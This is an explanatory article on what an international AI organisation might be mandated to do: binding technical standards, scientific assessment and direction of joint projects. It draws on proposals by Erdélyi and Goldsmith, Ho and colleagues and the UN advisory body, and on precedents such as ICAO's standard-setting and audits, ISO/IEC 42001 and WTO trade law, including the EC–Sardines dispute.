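# What an International AI Organisation Would Be Mandated to Do: Binding Technical Standards, Scientific Assessment and Direction of Public-Interest Projects

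## The three mandates and where they come from

An international organisation is a body that states set up by agreement to do a job none of them can do well alone. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers its founding text gives it. For example, the mandate of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) includes writing safety rules for air travel but not running an airline. Since 2018, researchers, a group of former world leaders and a United Nations (UN) advisory body have discussed such organisations for artificial intelligence (AI). Their ideas differ a great deal, but three tasks recur: setting technical standards that bind states, assessing the science for governments, and directing public-interest AI projects that states fund jointly.

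### Treaties, organisations and binding rules

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and each state then ratifies it by confirming, often after a vote in its parliament, that it accepts the obligations. The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and only for those states. Signature alone therefore creates few duties. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which eighteen countries and the European Union had signed, was still not binding in March 2026 because it awaited ratification.

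Many treaties contain only promises between the parties, but others also create an organisation with its own staff, budget and legal personality (the capacity to sign contracts and conclude agreements in its own name). Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, define such a body by three conditions: it is founded by an international agreement, it has at least three members (sometimes two), and at least one of its organs (standing parts such as an assembly or a council) has "a will distinct from that of its members". For example, if a council can adopt a rule by majority vote, the rule is the organisation's decision even if some members opposed it. The G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty, and lawyers class them as informal organisations.

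A rule is binding when a state is legally obliged to follow it. The best-known international texts on AI are voluntary, meaning that states are only invited to follow them. Governments that adhere to the 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. UNESCO's recommendation on AI has the same status.

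Many rules fall between the two. Erdélyi and Goldsmith borrow a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who grade rules on precision, obligation, and delegation, meaning whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. "Hard law" scores high on all three, and "soft law" falls short on at least one. For example, a treaty article that obliges states to "promote safe AI" is soft because it is too vague for anyone to check compliance, and a precise published test procedure is soft if no one is obliged to follow it.

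States may choose soft rules because they are quick to agree and easy to revise, although they influence behaviour less. Hard rules make promises more credible, because backing out has worse consequences, and they save states from repeatedly renegotiating the same points. However, they take a long time to agree, restrict a government's freedom, and adapt badly when circumstances change.

### A rule, a report, a funded programme

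The first mandate is to set binding technical standards. A technical standard is a written specification of how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test, precise enough for someone to check compliance. For AI, it might specify how a developer must test a model for its ability to assist a cyberattack before release. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets such standards for aviation. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives the example of a plane that can fly from New York to Geneva without a new safety audit on landing, because both countries work to the same standards. ICAO standards are binding only to a degree, because a state may depart from one if it notifies the organisation of the difference. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog article by Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University,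 discusses this mechanism.

The second mandate is scientific assessment. Experts review existing research in a structured way and write a report telling governments what the research supports, how confident they are, and where they disagree. They do no new experiments and do not choose the policy. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites one IPCC assessment that had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers.

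The third mandate is the strategic direction of public-interest projects, and its output is a funded programme. Strategic direction means the power to choose a joint programme's goals, priorities and budget, rather than to run its daily work. A project is in the public interest here when its results are for everyone rather than for one firm or state. In AI, the usual candidates are safety research, shared computing and open models. The standard example is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its Council sets the programme and the budget, a Scientific Policy Committee evaluates experiments, and each member's contribution depends on its national income.

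Rules, programmes and reports place very different burdens on a state. It may have to change its law to follow a rule, and it has to pay to join a programme. A report creates no duty, although it may change what governments are later willing to agree to.

### From a single forum to lists of functions

Erdélyi and Goldsmith made one of the early proposals for a dedicated body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). They worried that countries would each write their own AI rules, that the rules would conflict across borders, and that governments would then find it politically difficult to withdraw them. The IAIO would set standards and bring officials, companies and academics together early for discussion.

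Erdélyi and Goldsmith consider how strong such a body should be by working through six trade-offs between hard and soft arrangements. On several of them, AI seems to call for the hard option, because violations would be difficult to detect, one country's policy would affect others, and the prospect of an economic or military lead would tempt states to cheat. They conclude that an organisation with binding powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce would suit the task better. Yet they recommend starting with non-binding guidelines and a light, informal structure, because nobody knew which problems AI would raise and states had no consensus to build on. Their precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a loose arrangement that gradually became the World Trade Organization. Their IAIO therefore covers only the first mandate, technical standards, and those standards would not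 be binding at first.

The other two mandates entered the discussion at about the same time. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the idea of an IPCC for AI to a 2018 plan by France and Canada, which later became the Global Partnership on AI. The review also describes proposals by Kemp and others that come close to covering all three mandates. An expert panel would assess the state of AI every three years and issue quick reports on special topics. A "Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law" would promote treaties on neglected issues. A UN AI Research Organization would build "AI technologies in the public interest" and do basic research under careful conditions. However, these were separate bodies, and the coordinator would have encouraged others to make binding rules rather than issue its own.

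The paper by Ho and colleagues, whose authors came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, starts from functions. It identifies eight jobs that someone might need to do internationally and then groups them into four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) The authors doubt whether enough research on advanced AI exists to assess, and they fear that governments would politicise the work.
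- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Here the difficulties are speed, since international standard-setting is slow, and the incentive to join. One suggested incentive is for states to restrict imports of AI from countries that the organisation has not certified.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute access to countries that the market serves badly. It might also spread dangerous capabilities, because the same general-purpose system can serve good and bad ends.
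- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them large computing resources, on the pattern of CERN. It would need access to models that companies guard closely, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the systems are built.

The Collaborative and the Safety Project both fall under the third mandate, to the extent that states set the goals and budgets of both. Ho and colleagues do not argue that their grouping is the best one.

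*International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. This sorting is also useful because names can mislead. For instance, Robert Trager and others propose an "International AI Organization" that has little in common with Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum. It would certify whole countries, and members would put up trade barriers against those without a certificate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that Trager's organisation might be part of the UN or separate from it, even as a non-governmental body.

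The UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 experts from 33 countries, according to the UN. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared that December. It listed seven functions and divided them into fifteen smaller ones, each with an estimate of how long it would take to set up. The final report of September 2024 kept the seven functions and ranked them by "hardness", from scientific consensus at the soft end to compliance at the hard end, with standards third and joint work on data, computing and talent fifth.

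The table sets the three mandates against these lists.

| Mandate | Ho and colleagues | *International AI Institutions* | UN AI Advisory Body, interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding technical standards | Set safety norms and standards; support their implementation | Coordination of policy and regulation | Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk frameworks |
| Scientific assessment | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Scientific consensus-building | Regular assessment of AI's directions and implications |
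| Direction of public-interest projects | Safety research; development of frontier AI | International joint research | Collaboration on talent, computing, data sets and open models |
| Wholly or partly outside the three | Monitoring compliance; control of inputs such as chips; distribution of access | Political consensus-building; enforcement; emergency response; distribution of benefits | Interoperability of national rules; wider economic enablers; incident reporting and emergency response; compliance and accountability |

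The match in the first row is looser than it looks, because the UN experts used standard-setting to mean developing agreed standards with existing standards organisations. They thought this would take 12 to 24 months to institutionalise. They listed negotiating binding frameworks separately, as "norm elaboration", and gave it 24 to 36 months. A mandate for binding standards combines the two, so the longer timetable applies.

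### What the three mandates leave out

The clearest omission from the three mandates is a power to respond to emergencies. The interim report raised the possibility of a standing capacity to react to AI incidents across borders, including "off-switches", and the literature review mentions the World Health Organization's alarm for international health emergencies as a possible model. An assessment panel can warn of a danger, but it reports on a schedule, and a standard takes effect too late for an incident already under way.

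Enforcement is the other large gap. Proposals of this type are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The UN experts estimated 36 months each for enforcement, verification and emergency response, the longest estimates on their list. After consulting governments and others, they wrote in the final version that such functions would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce "has not been made thus far". They allowed that this could change if, for example, someone were developing AI systems that nobody could control.

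In practice, setting a standard is hard to separate from enforcing it. ICAO audits its members' safety oversight, and states can close their airspace to carriers from countries that fall short. Ho and colleagues placed standards, help with implementation and monitoring in a single institution for similar reasons. A body that issues binding standards will probably need some way to find out whether states apply them, even if it cannot punish those that don't.

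### Proposals for one organisation with all three

Proposals that place all three mandates in a single organisation are much rarer than proposals for one of them. Huang's July 2026 article comes close. It argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China had proposed a body of that name a year earlier, and states signed its founding agreement the same month the article appeared, but the design in the article is Huang's own. A framework treaty would come first, and protocols with firmer obligations would follow as states agreed on them. The organisation would adopt binding standards for high-risk uses of AI, prepared by standing committees of safety specialists. Separate units, each with its own voting rules, would run a shared computing pool and a facility for evaluating frontier models, and all would answer to one governing council. Advanced member states would pay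 into a fund for technology transfer.

Huang gives several reasons for a single treaty body. Under separate national laws, developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, multinational companies face conflicting demands, and some problems fall to no regulator. General-purpose international bodies lack the technical knowledge. An assembly in which every state has an equal vote would also give poorer countries leverage that they lack in clubs of rich ones. The proposal is weakest on scientific assessment. Its specialist committees exist to inform the standards, and the article describes nothing like an IPCC report addressed to all governments. Its main precedents, ICAO and CERN, each owe their reputation to a fairly narrow job, so they don't settle whether one body could do all three jobs.

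Other designs combine two of the mandates. Whitfield, whose work the literature review summarises, proposes a UN framework convention on AI with enforceable rules in a protocol, an inspection authority and a scientific panel. Ho and colleagues think that the Commission and the Safety Project make "an obvious pairing". The UN experts sketched an agency that might one day set safety standards, verify compliance and promote peaceful uses, but for now they recommended a separate scientific panel, standards exchange and fund, served by a small office. They had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2026) argues instead for a body led by the European Union with one core mission, preventing catastrophe.

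The disagreement over whether to have one body or several is largely about two competing considerations. A combined organisation can offer states access to jointly funded technology in return for accepting its standards. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility, and the UN experts suggested that pooled research might form part of a deal on enforceable limits. But Ho and colleagues also want a clear buffer between the scientists who assess AI and the governments that act on the results. That buffer is harder to keep if a finding in the organisation's own report can trigger a binding rule or decide which of its projects receives money, because governments would then have a strong reason to fight over the report's wording.

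### Five questions for comparing mandates

*International AI Institutions* ends by criticising most proposals as vague about the specific attributes a new body would need. Existing organisations are easier to examine because they have founding texts, budgets and a history. Five questions show how they differ.

1. What legal power does the founding text give the body? A power to adopt standards is different from a power to recommend them, and a body may have great influence with very little formal authority.
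2. Who decides? It may be all members by consensus, a majority, or a smaller board. In the IAEA a Board of Governors oversees the work throughout the year, while the General Conference of all members meets annually. Experts may draft a text that only governments can approve.
3. What must a state do afterwards? It may have to change its law, give notice that it will apply a different rule, send in a report, or do nothing.
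4. Who pays? Fixed contributions make a budget predictable, while voluntary ones give large donors influence. Some would look beyond states altogether: Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a global body for generative AI that the companies themselves would finance, with no conditions attached to the money.
5. What does the record show? Formal acceptance is weak evidence by itself. Research on treaties has found states that keep to the letter of a rule while evading its purpose, and also voluntary norms that changed behaviour without any legal force. The useful evidence is what states did differently once the body had issued its rule or report or started its programme, and how long that took.

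## Civil aviation: standards that bind unless a state opts out

In November 1944, representatives of 54 nations met in Chicago to plan how civil aviation would work after the war. They agreed on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, which took effect in 1947 and created ICAO. ICAO now has 193 member states and says it maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, grouped in 19 Annexes to the Convention, on subjects such as pilot licences, airports and accident investigation.

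### The power to make standards

Under Article 37 of the Convention, each state promises to work with the others towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its aviation rules. The article instructs ICAO to adopt international standards for this purpose. The subjects it covers are eleven listed items, from airworthiness to log books, and any other matter that concerns the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. ICAO used that open clause to adopt standards on aircraft noise in 1971 and on carbon dioxide emissions in 2017, two subjects that are not on the 1944 list.

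Article 54 makes the Council responsible for adopting standards, not the Assembly, in which every member has one vote. The Assembly elects the Council every three years. The Convention originally provided for 21 seats, and there are now 36. In these elections, the Assembly must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to every major region. The large aviation countries can therefore usually expect a seat, but none has a veto.

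Under Article 90, a new Annex needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, currently 24 states. By practice, the same rule applies to amendments. The Council then sends the text to all members. It takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of members (97 of 193) register their disapproval. Silence counts as acceptance, and no state has to ratify the text. According to the guide *ICAO Amendment Process*, a majority has never disapproved an amendment.

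A single state that objects to a standard can instead use Article 38, which doesn't require anyone's permission. If the state finds full compliance impracticable, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule, it must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, the state has sixty days from adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. The Council then informs all other members.

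The notice duty covers standards but not recommended practices. A standard is a specification that ICAO considers necessary for safety or regularity, and a recommended practice is one that it considers desirable. In Annex 19, on safety management, for example, a standard provides that states "shall" set minimum qualifications for their technical safety staff, while a recommended practice provides that they "should" take measures, such as adequate pay, to recruit and keep qualified people.

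### From a proposal to national law

Proposals for new standards come from accident investigations, the Assembly, regional bodies, individual states and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A panel of experts nominated by states and international organisations usually writes the draft. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, describes the panel's task as making rules that are practical for those who have to use them. The draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission, nineteen technically qualified people who advise the Council. ICAO then sends it to states and industry for comment, and the Commission revises it before the Council votes. The process typically takes about two years.

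The process can take much longer when the subject is new or expensive, as it did for the standard that limits carbon dioxide emissions from aeroplanes. The expert body for that standard was a specialised environmental committee instead of an ordinary panel, but the steps were otherwise similar.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | The Assembly asked the Council to develop a carbon dioxide standard for aircraft |
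| February 2016 | ICAO's Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection agreed on the limits, and the draft then went to states for comment |
| March 2017 | The Council adopted the standard as Volume III of Annex 16 |
| July 2017 | The standard took effect |
| 2020 | The limits began to apply to new types of aeroplane |
| January 2021 | The US Environmental Protection Agency published a rule that put the limits into American law |
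| 2023 | The limits began to apply to types already in production |
| February 2024 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its rule on how manufacturers must show compliance |
| 2028 | Manufacturers must stop producing aeroplanes that fail the standard |

The Council adopted the limits more than six years after the Assembly's request, and the United States, home of Boeing, wrote them into law a year after they were due to apply to new designs. Ordinary amendments move faster. The Council adopted Amendment 54 to Annex 11, on air traffic services, on 2 April 2025, and it was to take effect on 4 August except for any part that a majority of states had disapproved by then (ICAO 2025). States usually have until November of the same year to start applying such a change.

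In most countries an ICAO standard has no effect on an airline or a pilot until the government writes it into national law. Fiji does this through three tiers of acts, regulations and standards documents, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025). These are meant to ensure conformity with ICAO's standards and recommended practices "where deemed appropriate", so Fiji makes the final decision.

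Many states have trouble with this last step. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that a third of member states struggle to set up procedures for amending their aviation law in time. Some lack a timetable, some don't consult the right technical and legal experts, and many have too few qualified people to write the rules. A working paper to the ICAO Assembly argued for a new way of choosing the dates when standards start to apply, because aviation systems have become more complex and connected.

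### Why states apply the standards

The main incentive to comply is in Article 33. If a state certifies an aircraft as airworthy or licenses a pilot, all other members must recognise the certificate or licence, provided the state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Because of this mutual recognition, a plane from New York does not need a new safety audit in Geneva.

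A state that departs from a standard puts this benefit at risk. Under Article 39, if an aircraft fails an international standard of airworthiness, its certificate must carry a complete list of the failures. A pilot's licence must likewise list every way in which the pilot falls short of the licensing standard. Article 40 then bars the aircraft or pilot from international flights unless each state on the route gives permission. Opting out is therefore lawful but can harm the state, depending on whether other governments give that permission.

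Those governments have further powers under bilateral air services agreements, which determine the airlines that may fly between two countries. More than 4,000 of these agreements exist. Since the 1970s a growing number have included safety clauses, which typically let one side ask for consultations about the other's safety oversight and suspend its airlines' rights if the problem continues. The FAA also rates countries on whether they supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, and the European Union publishes a list of airlines it bans.

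Thailand felt the effect of these powers in 2015. An ICAO audit early that year found serious weaknesses in how the Thai authorities certified airlines. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO publicly flagged a "significant safety concern". In December the FAA lowered Thailand to its Category 2, which prevents a country's airlines from opening new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and put its airlines through certification again. ICAO withdrew the flag in October 2017, but Thailand did not regain the top American rating until April 2025. Other states imposed all of these restrictions on the strength of ICAO's finding, and ICAO itself grounded no airlines.

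The Convention contains formal penalties. If the Council decides that an airline is not conforming to a final ruling in a dispute, all members must close their airspace to it, and the Assembly must suspend the vote of a state in default. These penalties apply only after one state has brought a dispute against another, so they are of little use for enforcing routine compliance.

### Audits and published scores

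ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The auditors examine governments and not airlines. They check whether a state has aviation laws, a functioning authority, enough trained inspectors, and a system for finding and correcting safety problems. For the audits of 2022 to 2024 they worked from a list of 790 questions, leaving out any that did not apply, such as questions on aircraft design for a country that designs none. The score is a simple percentage:

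Effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

For example, a state with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question counts equally in this figure, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety. Anyone can compare countries' results in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. A significant safety concern is a separate, more urgent finding that a state is letting, say, an airline operate without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

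By mid-2026 ICAO had collected audit data on 187 states, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). Large countries take part too, including China and the United States, which were both audited in 2024. The average score of the 159 states in the current system rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% at the end of 2024. For 2025, ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives an average of 69%, and the trade publication Aviación al Día gives 69.8%.

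These averages hide a large gap between law and practice. At the end of 2024, states scored 78% on having adequate aviation legislation but only 57% on resolving the safety problems they had identified. The gap is widest in western and central Africa, where states scored 83% on legislation, close to Europe's 85%, but 36% on resolving problems, about half of Europe's score. Staff shortages explain much of the gap. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, often because industry pays better. Annex 19 requires states to give their authorities enough qualified staff, but it only recommends measures for recruiting and keeping them, such as adequate pay.

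States do not improve steadily either. Among repeat audits over the decade, 50 gave a higher score than the previous one, by 21 points on average, and 39 gave a lower one, by 15 points on average. ICAO's conclusion that states tend to improve with each audit is true on average, but more than two in five of these audits recorded a decline.

It is harder to say how many accidents the audits have prevented. There have been fewer fatal accidents than ICAO projected from the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft technology and other safety measures also improved over those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits.

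The programme is also small for its task. The Assembly's 2022 budget covered only part of the programme's cost, and ICAO relies on governments to lend it experts. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and related activities and postponed seven. It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. Some scores are now so old that the official in charge of the programme wants to explore a time limit on them.

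### Differences that states do not report

ICAO's audits also found that just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences between their own rules and ICAO's and reporting them under Article 38. Annex 15 also requires states to publish significant differences in the national handbook that pilots and airlines consult, and 80% of states have difficulty doing so.

The absence of a notice is therefore poor evidence that a state complies. A government may not know that it has a difference to report, because to find one, officials must understand the standard, know what happens in their own airports and airlines, and compare the two. ICAO lists staff shortages, the complicated wording of its own standards, and the difficulty of judging compliance among the obstacles to reporting. Deliberate evasion is probably not the main reason that states fail to report differences.

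These figures count against an argument in Jianyun Huang's Völkerrechtsblog article on a world AI organisation. Huang credits the near-universal adoption of ICAO standards to Article 38, not to sanctions, and argues that a culture of compliance grows because states must disclose their departures where their peers can see them. Peer visibility probably helps, but so many states fail to report that notices alone can't provide it. The audits provide more of it because they don't depend on a state's own account. The Thai case also suggests that visibility works best when another government is ready to restrict flights.

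### Are the standards binding?

Lawyers disagree about this, and both sides can point to the text of the Convention.

Those who consider the standards binding start from Article 38, because a duty to give notice of a difference makes little sense unless a state that gives no notice has to comply. There would also be no reason to let a majority of states block a standard if each could ignore it. Article 84 allows a state to bring a dispute over the Annexes as well as the Convention. States cannot opt out over the high seas, because Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air the rules in force there.

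The opposing side answers that a state can opt out of any other standard whenever it "deems it necessary", that nobody reviews that judgement, and that an obligation a state can cancel by letter is hardly an obligation. They also argue that the Annexes are not part of the treaty. States normally say so when they want an annex to have treaty force, but under Article 54 the Council calls the standards Annexes "for convenience". Changes to the Annexes, unlike changes to the Convention itself, do not need ratification. Finally, several of the promises are qualified. Under Article 28, for instance, states provide airports and navigation services to ICAO standards only "so far as" they find it practicable.

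Albisinni (2022) takes the second view, describing the standards as highly effective although "not formally binding". Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile of the organisation on a recruitment site, likewise calls it "not a global regulator" and says its standards never override national rules.

In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about states that neither apply a standard nor report a difference. Both accept that a state that has given notice is free of the standard. A state that does neither breaks Article 38, because the duty to notify is in the treaty itself, but the sides dispute whether it also breaks the standard. "Binding unless a state opts out" is therefore a fair description of the default, although many states neither comply nor opt out and usually face no legal penalty. On the scale of hard and soft law that Erdélyi and Goldsmith use, ICAO standards are precise, but the obligation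 is conditional. The ozone treaty goes further, since a majority of its parties can tighten some controls for everyone.

### The conditions that made it work

The first advantage is that an aircraft on an international flight has to physically enter another country's airspace and land at its airport, and the host government can refuse. Nearly every state also sends flights abroad, so each has a reason both to demand the standards and to meet them. The proposed AI organisation modelled on ICAO would have to create this leverage artificially, because a foreign user can reach an AI model over the internet without anything crossing a guarded border.

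Few companies build large aircraft, which also helps. The carbon dioxide standard directly affects only the governments of the handful of countries with manufacturers such as Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and COMAC. These companies sell worldwide and have a strong incentive to design to ICAO's limits, so other countries receive compliant aeroplanes without doing much themselves. This may partly explain why airworthiness has the highest audit score of any area, at 82.5%. The average is about 66% for airports and air traffic control, which each country has to organise itself.

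Accidents in aviation are also hard to hide. The lawyer Jiefang Huang points out in the thesis *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (2009) that even fairly minor crashes can make the front pages. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. Deaths nevertheless rose from 296 to 387, including 260 from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025. When an aircraft from one member state has a fatal accident in another, Article 26 of the Convention requires the state where it happened to open an inquiry and admit observers from the state of registry. Investigators' recommendations can then become proposals for new standards. The weakness is that only 44% of states have an independent accident investigation authority.

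ICAO has also dealt mostly with technical matters on which governments had little reason to disagree. They had more reason to disagree on climate policy, because limits on emissions impose unequal costs. The Assembly placed climate change within ICAO's work in 1992, but it did not approve a worldwide scheme for offsetting airlines' emissions until 2016, after the European Union had provoked a dispute by extending its carbon market to foreign flights. Participation in the scheme is voluntary until 2027. ICAO had the legal power to act through the Annex procedure throughout, so the delay came from a lack of agreement among governments.

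Timing also mattered. The Chicago Convention replaced two earlier aviation treaties, signed in Paris in 1919 and Havana in 1928, so its drafters had rules to build on. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on institutions that might serve as models for AI, adds that formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War than now, when many formal and informal bodies compete over the same policies.

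## ISO, IEC, ITU and Codex: voluntary standards that other laws make binding

The Chicago Convention gives ICAO a procedure for making its own standards binding. Most bodies that write technical standards, including those now writing them for AI, have no such procedure, so companies and governments are free to ignore what they publish. But some of their standards gain legal force because another law refers to them. A trade treaty may require governments to base their regulations on international standards, or a regional law may treat a company that follows a standard as complying with the law.

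### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly set up the main international committee on AI standards, SC 42, in 2017. ISO and IEC are private associations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some of these bodies are government agencies, while others are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs SC 42's secretariat. SC 42 is part of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, and its programme includes basic terminology, data, trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It had published only six standards by December 2020. ISO now lists 59 of its standards as contributing to the UN's development goals.

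Each country has one vote. A new standard starts as a proposal, which the committee's members must approve, and several of them must promise to provide experts. The experts write a draft and revise it after comments. The national members then vote on it over twelve weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from other countries, are against. Abstentions don't count. ISO gives its committees 18, 24 or 36 months for a project.

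Organisations with liaison status, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO, can comment on drafts but not vote. ISO funds its central office from members' subscriptions and the sale of standards. Employers, often companies, usually pay for the experts' time and travel.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty-based UN agency. Its members are governments, and companies and universities can join its technical work. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. Most technical Recommendations go through a fast procedure. Once a study group considers a draft mature, governments and member companies have four weeks to comment, and the draft is approved if nobody makes a substantive comment. In March 2025 ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products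 run on.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which states have no role. Individual engineers or companies, depending on the project, join a ballot group for each standard. A standard is approved if at least 75% of the group returns a ballot and 75% of the votes are in favour. IEEE's best-known standard on AI ethics, IEEE 7000, describes how designers can identify the values that a system affects and turn them into design requirements.

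### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should run its AI work, not how well an AI system must perform. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would apply it roughly as follows.

1. The company decides which of its AI systems and activities the standard will cover. It records its own role, such as developer or user, and identifies the people with an interest in the systems, including applicants.
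2. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out.
3. Staff assess the risks and choose measures to reduce them. They compare their choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex, on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and write down which controls they use and why they left out the others.
4. They assess how the software could affect individuals, groups and society, for instance by rejecting older applicants unfairly.
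5. The company provides money, training and documentation, runs the systems as planned, and repeats the assessments at set intervals or after a major change.
6. It monitors the results, audits itself, reports to senior managers and corrects what has gone wrong.

A company can then pay an independent certification firm to check all this, because ISO does not certify anyone. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

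The standard sets no maximum error rate and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A certificate is therefore evidence that the company examined whether its software treats older applicants unfairly, but not that the software treats them fairly. Companies may still want one because customers can rely on recognising it instead of investigating each supplier. Standards in general reduce information costs in this way, as de Amstalden (2014) notes in *International Food Standards under WTO Law*.

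### How trade law gives standards force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties that bind nearly all trading countries. One of them, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, is meant to stop governments from using product rules as hidden protection for their own industries. The agreement uses "standard" for voluntary rules and "technical regulation" for mandatory ones. Under Article 2.4, as it appears in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard "as a basis for" it if one exists or is nearly complete. The government is exempt if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as health, national security or the prevention of deception.

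Article 2.5 also gives countries an incentive to follow international standards. A WTO panel will presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows an international standard and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement, although another country can try to prove otherwise.

Food safety and animal and plant health fall under a separate agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures. Its Article 3 similarly requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist. A measure that conforms to the standard is presumed legal, and a government that wants stricter protection needs a scientific justification. For food safety, the agreement names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the body that sets the relevant standards. The UN's food and health agencies founded Codex in the early 1960s. Its members are governments, which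 try to agree by consensus but can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

### EC–Sardines: a voluntary standard decides a dispute

A dispute between Peru and the European Communities, the EU's predecessor in trade law, concerned a Codex standard for tinned fish. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species to carry the name "sardines" on a tin: *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, and wanted to sell it under a name such as "Peruvian sardines". The Codex standard covered 21 species, reserving the plain name "sardines" for the European one but allowing the other 20 to use "X sardines", where X was a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name.

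Peru requested talks in March 2001 and won before a WTO panel in May 2002. The Europeans appealed, and in September 2002 the Appellate Body ruled on four points in *European Communities* (2002) and upheld the panel's main finding.

**Article 2.4 also applied to regulations older than the WTO.** The Europeans argued that it covered only the drafting of new rules, and theirs predated the WTO's creation in 1995. The Appellate Body disagreed because the agreement also refers to "applying" regulations. It endorsed the panel's concern that governments could otherwise avoid a standard by passing their own rule before the standard was finished.

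The Europeans disputed that the Codex text was a relevant international standard, arguing that only standards adopted by consensus counted. The agreement's definition of a standard draws on the ISO and IEC definition but omits the word "consensus", and the judges took the omission to be deliberate.

The Europeans argued that they had used the standard as a basis for their regulation because both texts reserved "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, and that a "rational relationship" between the two was enough. The Appellate Body required a much closer relationship and held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. A government must also take account of every relevant part of the standard. The standard allowed "X sardines" as a name for the other species and the regulation prohibited it, so the two contradicted each other.

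**Was the standard ineffective or inappropriate?** Peru accepted that the European objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition were legitimate. The panel had required the Europeans to prove that the standard would not achieve them. The Appellate Body reversed this and required Peru to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate, but found that Peru had done so. The Europeans had argued that the standard would mislead their consumers, but the evidence did not establish that consumers in most member states had always associated "sardines" only with the European fish.

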